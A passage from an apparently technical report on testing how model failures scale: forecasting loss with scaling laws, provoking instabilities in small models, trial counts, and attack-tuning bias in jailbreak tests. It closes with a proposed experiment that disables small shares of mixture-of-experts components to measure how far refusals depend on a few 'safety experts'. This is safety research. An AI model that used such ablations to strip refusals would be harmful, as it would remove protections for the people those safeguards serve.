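The most direct test is to train a series of models with one recipe, fit a trend to the smaller ones and check whether it predicts the largest. Marin, an open-development project, did this with Delphi, a series of 88 dense runs. According to *Meta Models* (2026), 81 of these runs used up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations each and were used to fit the trend. The largest of the seven held-out runs used 10²³ operations, or 333 times as many. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the resulting scaling laws predict the performance of models 300 times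 larger to within 0.2%.

The result of such a test depends heavily on the formula. On the seven held-out runs, *Meta Models* reports an average error in loss of 0.149 for a Chinchilla fit, 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast and 0.009 for a neural network that corrects the Chinchilla fit. A researcher who used only the Chinchilla fit might have blamed scale for an error in the formula. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law fitted to the five smallest Pythia models mispredicted the larger models' results on a language test by 22%. Adding a floor to the formula cut the error to 6%, or to 10% for models trained on a deduplicated version of the same text.

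Marin also registers forecasts for its sparse models before training them. Its model with 129 billion total parameters finished within 1% of the predicted loss. Its largest model has 535 billion total parameters, of which 23 billion are active. The forecast for that model used runs 300 times smaller, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) by Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers. The model finished pre-training on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026).

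The team planned to keep improving the model during the run, and it did change the data mixture. Such changes could push the loss below the forecast even if the scaling law held, so a loss above the forecast would be clearer evidence against the law.

### How a small error in the exponent grows

Suppose two researchers fit the law *L* = *aC*^(−*b*) to the same runs, where *L* is the reducible loss (the part above the floor) and *C* is compute. One gets an exponent of 0.050 and the other 0.048, and their curves agree at the top of the fitted range. After a further 10,000-fold increase in compute, the ratio of their predictions is

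10,000^0.050 / 10,000^0.048 = 10,000^0.002 ≈ 1.019.

The predicted reducible losses differ by about 1.9%. Making up that difference takes about 45% more compute, because 1.45^0.050 is also about 1.019.

The two laws are almost indistinguishable on the small runs, differing by at most 0.9% over a hundredfold fitted range. If the reducible loss is 0.5, that is a gap of less than 0.005, close to the typical error of the joint MoE law on its held-out runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) studies this problem, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data almost equally well. A careful researcher would make a forecast with every law that fits nearly as well as the best one, and would treat a large model's result as a surprise only if it fell outside the range of all those forecasts.

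A model's loss can be within 1% of the forecast while the model is much less efficient than predicted. If the total loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.4, a 1% error in the total is 3.3% of the reducible loss. At an exponent of 0.050, that error corresponds to nearly twice the compute.

### Changing one quantity at a time

In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion total parameters. They varied the number and size of experts separately while keeping active feed-forward parameters fixed. The best expert size changed with active parameters but barely with total parameters. At 50 million active parameters, the best experts were a quarter to half as wide as an ordinary feed-forward layer. At 300 million, they were an eighth as wide or less.

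One of their results probably came from the amount of training data, though it looked like an effect of model size. Sparse models never beat dense ones at 10 or 20 million active parameters, but at 50 million and above, even badly configured sparse models often did. When the team trained the 10-million models on 20 times as much data and the 20-million models on five times as much, the results came close to those of the 50-million models.

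Sparsity is hard to isolate because adding experts also adds parameters. A set of four comparisons can help to separate the possible causes.

| Change to each MoE layer | The failure should get worse if it depends on |
|---|---|
| Double the experts | Total parameters, sparsity or number of experts |
| Double the experts and the number chosen | Total parameters, active parameters or number of experts |
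| Double the experts and the number chosen, and halve their width | Number of experts, or their narrowness |
| Double the width of each expert | Total or active parameters |

If sparsity is the only cause, the failure will get worse only when the layer has more experts but still chooses the same number for each token. Doubling the experts this way also halves the number of tokens each one receives, so the researcher should repeat the test with twice the data. After Trinity Large's routing collapsed, Arcee could have tried the same 4-of-256 routing in its 26-billion-parameter model. If that model's routing had also collapsed, the test would have shown that the failure did not need 400 billion parameters.

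Few organisations can make such comparisons at full size. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes how Marin first planned a model with 360 billion total parameters, then found a way to train one with 535 billion while keeping about 23 billion active. Training both would have tested the effect of total size fairly cleanly, but the larger run alone was expected to occupy 768 Nvidia GB200 processors for about 80 days.

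### Provoking a large model's failure in a small one

Researchers can sometimes reproduce a large model's training instability in a small model by raising the learning rate. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* for two failures that others had reported in large dense models. One was the growth of attention scores, which Kimi K2's developers later faced. The other, in which the model's output scores become extremely negative late in training, appeared in a model with only 2.4 million parameters.

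The remedies used in large models also worked in the small ones. Rescaling the queries and keys let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train at a learning rate of 0.3. Without rescaling, training broke down at lower learning rates as models grew, so a rate that was safe for a small model could be unsafe for a larger one.

Wortsman and colleagues also used the trend to predict a failure. Every run in which the largest attention score passed 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores at each learning rate and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model, and it diverged with a score close to the forecast.

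They found a second warning sign in the gradients, which shrank as models grew, eventually to about the size of AdamW's constant ε. Lowering ε improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate. The same constant later contributed to the shrinking experts in the 60-billion-parameter sparse model described earlier, but lowering it there brought no matching gain in task scores.

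Marin used a similar stress test on a small sparse model before its 535-billion-parameter run. When a new optimizer was training the embedding table, the largest gradient spike at the normal learning rate was about 6 times the median, which looked harmless. The largest spike was about 60 times the median at 1.2 times the normal rate, and about 700 times the median at 1.4 times the normal rate. Dial and his colleagues switched the embedding table to a different optimizer, and the problem went away.

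A high learning rate can also cause failures in a small model that a large model would never have at its normal rate. The case for a shared cause is stronger if the same internal quantity grows in both models and the same remedy works in both. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not sudden loss spikes. Some failures appear only after long training. At Marin, leaving out a penalty on large output scores made the loss blow up only in models trained well past the usual amount of data.

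Researchers can also introduce a suspected fault deliberately and see which measurements detect it. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the precision of part of the attention calculation in a sparse model with 8 billion total parameters. In one run, the pattern of weight updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss rose. If a small model's run ends before the loss rises, a researcher who tracks only the loss could wrongly conclude that the model is free of the fault.

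### Same post-training, or same weights

For a security test, every model in the series should have the same post-training. Even models from one developer may not meet this condition. Four of the six models in the *K2-Horizon* (2026) family, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, share a 22-trillion-token corpus and a pre-training recipe, but the developer adapted their post-training to each size, partly because small models tended to fall into repetitive loops. If the released chat versions differ in how often they refuse, the reason could be post-training as well as size.

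A tester can instead start from the base checkpoints, saved before post-training, and give each one the same safety training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Marin's open post-training software, which could provide a starting point. The training should be simple, because a complicated recipe may fail at some sizes. The usual reinforcement learning on mathematics made the smallest K2-Horizon model's outputs lose too much variety, and the developers had to change the recipe.

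A researcher can test whether deployment affects a failure by keeping the weights fixed and changing the number of devices, the other requests in the batch or the capacity limits. If the failure changes, the weights alone can't explain it. Marin's software dropped 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments during its large training run because some experts were full. Software without capacity limits would keep those assignments, so the same weights can behave slightly differently in use than in training.

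### How many trials a clean result needs

A test can miss a rare failure by luck. If a failure has a 1% chance of appearing in each trial, the probability that it never appears in 100 independent trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

When *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 trials.

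For some training failures, a whole run counts as one trial. Before its large run, Marin found a numerical fault that made the size of a matrix collapse in about one run in ten. At that rate, five runs would show no collapse 59% of the time.

Rare failures can also seem to depend on model size when the number of times people see them depends on how much the model is used. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 100,000 at every size. A test with 1,000 prompts will miss it 99% of the time, but a popular model that answers a million requests a day will produce it about ten times a day. People would then know of the fault only in the popular model, which is often the large one.

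### What can defeat these tests

The number of seeds a test needs depends on what it measures. In *Slicing and Dicing*, the loss hardly varied across five seeds, but task scores varied more. One run per model size may be enough to fit a scaling law, but measuring a refusal rate may take many more.

Testing too few sizes is an even more common problem. If size has no effect, the scores of three models will still rise or fall consistently with size one time in three. With five models, the chance drops to one in 60. Testing more sizes also helps reveal trends that reverse, such as jailbreaks that work best on medium-sized models.

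A task can get worse with scale while the overall loss improves, so an average can also hide a reversal. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to track how the gaps between different kinds of test text change with scale. A security test could likewise report results separately for each type of harmful request.

Thresholds are a problem when a test records only success or failure. Marin's *About Delphi* explains that the Delphi forecasts avoid this problem by first predicting a gradual score, such as the probability of each possible answer. A second curve, fitted to other models, then converts that score to accuracy. In a refusal test, the probability that the model assigns to a refusal could serve as the gradual score.

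Retuning an attack for each model can also bias the comparison. Suppose the true success rate is 20% and an attacker tries 20 equally good versions on the same 100 prompts. The best version will score about 27% by luck. If the tester retunes the attack only for the large model, that model will look more vulnerable even when it isn't. The tester should use the same tuning budget for every model, measure success on prompts that weren't used for tuning, and also report the results of one unchanged attack on every model.

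Judge errors like those described earlier can introduce a similar bias. Suppose two models both give harmful answers 10% of the time and the judge catches 95% of them. If the judge also mistakes 2% of the small model's refusals for harmful answers and 12% of the large model's, the measured rates will be about 11% and 20%. Someone has to label a sample of each model's answers by hand to detect this.

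Large models are expensive to train, so the largest one usually gets the fewest seeds, which makes all these problems worse. Delphi has three runs at each of its two smaller held-out budgets but only one at the largest.

### Open models for research on scale

| Resource | Largest size reached | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmicro | 2.7 billion | Five small base models |
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion total | Weights, data, code and logs |
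| K2-Horizon | 375 billion total | Six models with data, logs and 380 checkpoints |
| Marin | 535 billion total | Weights, checkpoints, data recipe and code |
| Olmo-core 3 | 1.2 trillion, in a speed test only | Training software |
| Kimi K2 and K3 | 1.04 and 2.8 trillion total | Weights |

Wiggers (2026) explains in *Introducing Olmicro* that a suite of models sharing one recipe lets researchers study training under controlled conditions. The smallest Olmicro model has 275 million parameters, so many groups can repeat its training with several seeds. The model in *OLMoE* is also fully open and was trained on 5 trillion tokens.

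K2-Horizon offers the best match between a dense and a sparse model. Its 36-billion-parameter sparse model and 32-billion-parameter dense model were trained on the same corpus and have similar scores, although the sparse one has about a seventh as many active parameters. The family is less suitable for comparing sparse models of different sizes, because they also differ in training and architecture. The 375-billion-parameter model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and chooses 8 of 192 experts, while the 36-billion-parameter one was trained on 22 trillion and chooses 8 of 100. Only the smaller model uses experts inside attention.

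The Allen Institute for AI designed Olmo-core 3 to train sparse models in the trillion-parameter range (Wiggers, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, 2026). But its 1.2-trillion-parameter test used random, untrained routers (AI Founders, *Ai2's "Trillion-Parameter" MoE Stack Never Trained a Trillion-Parameter Model*, 2026). The test is evidence of how fast the software runs, but not of how a trained router would behave at that size.

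Open recipes also let other groups check whether a result depends on one laboratory's hardware or code. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) repeated the training of a 7-billion-parameter dense model with different software and processors and matched the original on held-out measurements. Nobody has published a similar reproduction of a trillion-parameter sparse model.

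### A test of the safety-expert finding

These resources are enough to test, without new pre-training, whether a small share of experts still supports many of the refusals in models with more than a trillion parameters. The table lists five suitable models. Its last column shows how many experts equal 0.195% of each model's total, the share behind the 22-point drop in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Model | Total parameters | Routed experts in the whole model | 0.195% of them |
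|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion | 1,024 | 2 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 36 billion | 4,500 | 9 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 billion | 11,136 | 22 |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 billion | 18,432 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 23,040 | 45 |

The test could also include Marin's 67-billion-parameter Snowball, a smaller relative of the 535-billion-parameter model. Adding DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would mean that the result for the largest models doesn't depend on Kimi K2 alone.

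Before the test, each base model gets the same refusal training, with three seeds, until it refuses about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests. Otherwise, a weakly trained model would have fewer refusals to lose. Updating all of K2's parameters would take at least 84 processors with 185 gibibytes of memory each just to hold the model's state, at the 16 bytes per parameter that Wojdyla gives for standard training. Training small added matrices instead would take much less memory, but the testers would have to do so for every model.

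Before seeing any results, the testers choose one published method for ranking experts. They rank the experts on one set of requests, then disable increasing shares of them in rank order and measure refusals on 1,000 new requests. As a control, they disable equal numbers of random experts from the same layers. For two refusal rates near 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, before counting variation between seeds. People label a sample of answers from every model, and the testers run general tests to check whether each model still works. All models run without capacity limits. The testers publish the totals but not the lists of experts, because the lists could help someone remove the safeguards.

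The mechanism transfers if disabling at most 1% of the experts in both trillion-parameter models lowers refusals by at least 10 points more than the random control does. The effect should appear with every seed, and general scores should fall by less than 2 points. The value transfers only if disabling 0.195% of experts lowers refusals by about 22 points, say between 17 and 27, at every size.

The testers can also measure how many experts it takes to lower refusals by 20 points in each model, and fit a power law to that number against the total number of experts. An exponent of 0 would mean that the number stays the same as the total grows, and an exponent of 1 would mean that it stays a fixed share of the total. If each count is uncertain by a factor of about 1.3, the exponent fitted to the five models in the table will be uncertain by about ±0.3. That is precise enough to tell a fixed number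 from a fixed share, but not to tell the earlier rough fit's exponent of 0.56 from 0.7.

The finding fails to transfer if the smaller models show the extra 10-point drop but the 95% interval for each trillion-parameter model lies entirely below 10 points. If only one of the two large models falls short, the cause is more likely to be something particular to that model than its size. If the intervals include 10 points, the test is inconclusive and needs more seeds. If OLMoE doesn't show the drop after the shared training either, the earlier results probably depended on how developers had trained their models to refuse, and the test can't show the effect of size.
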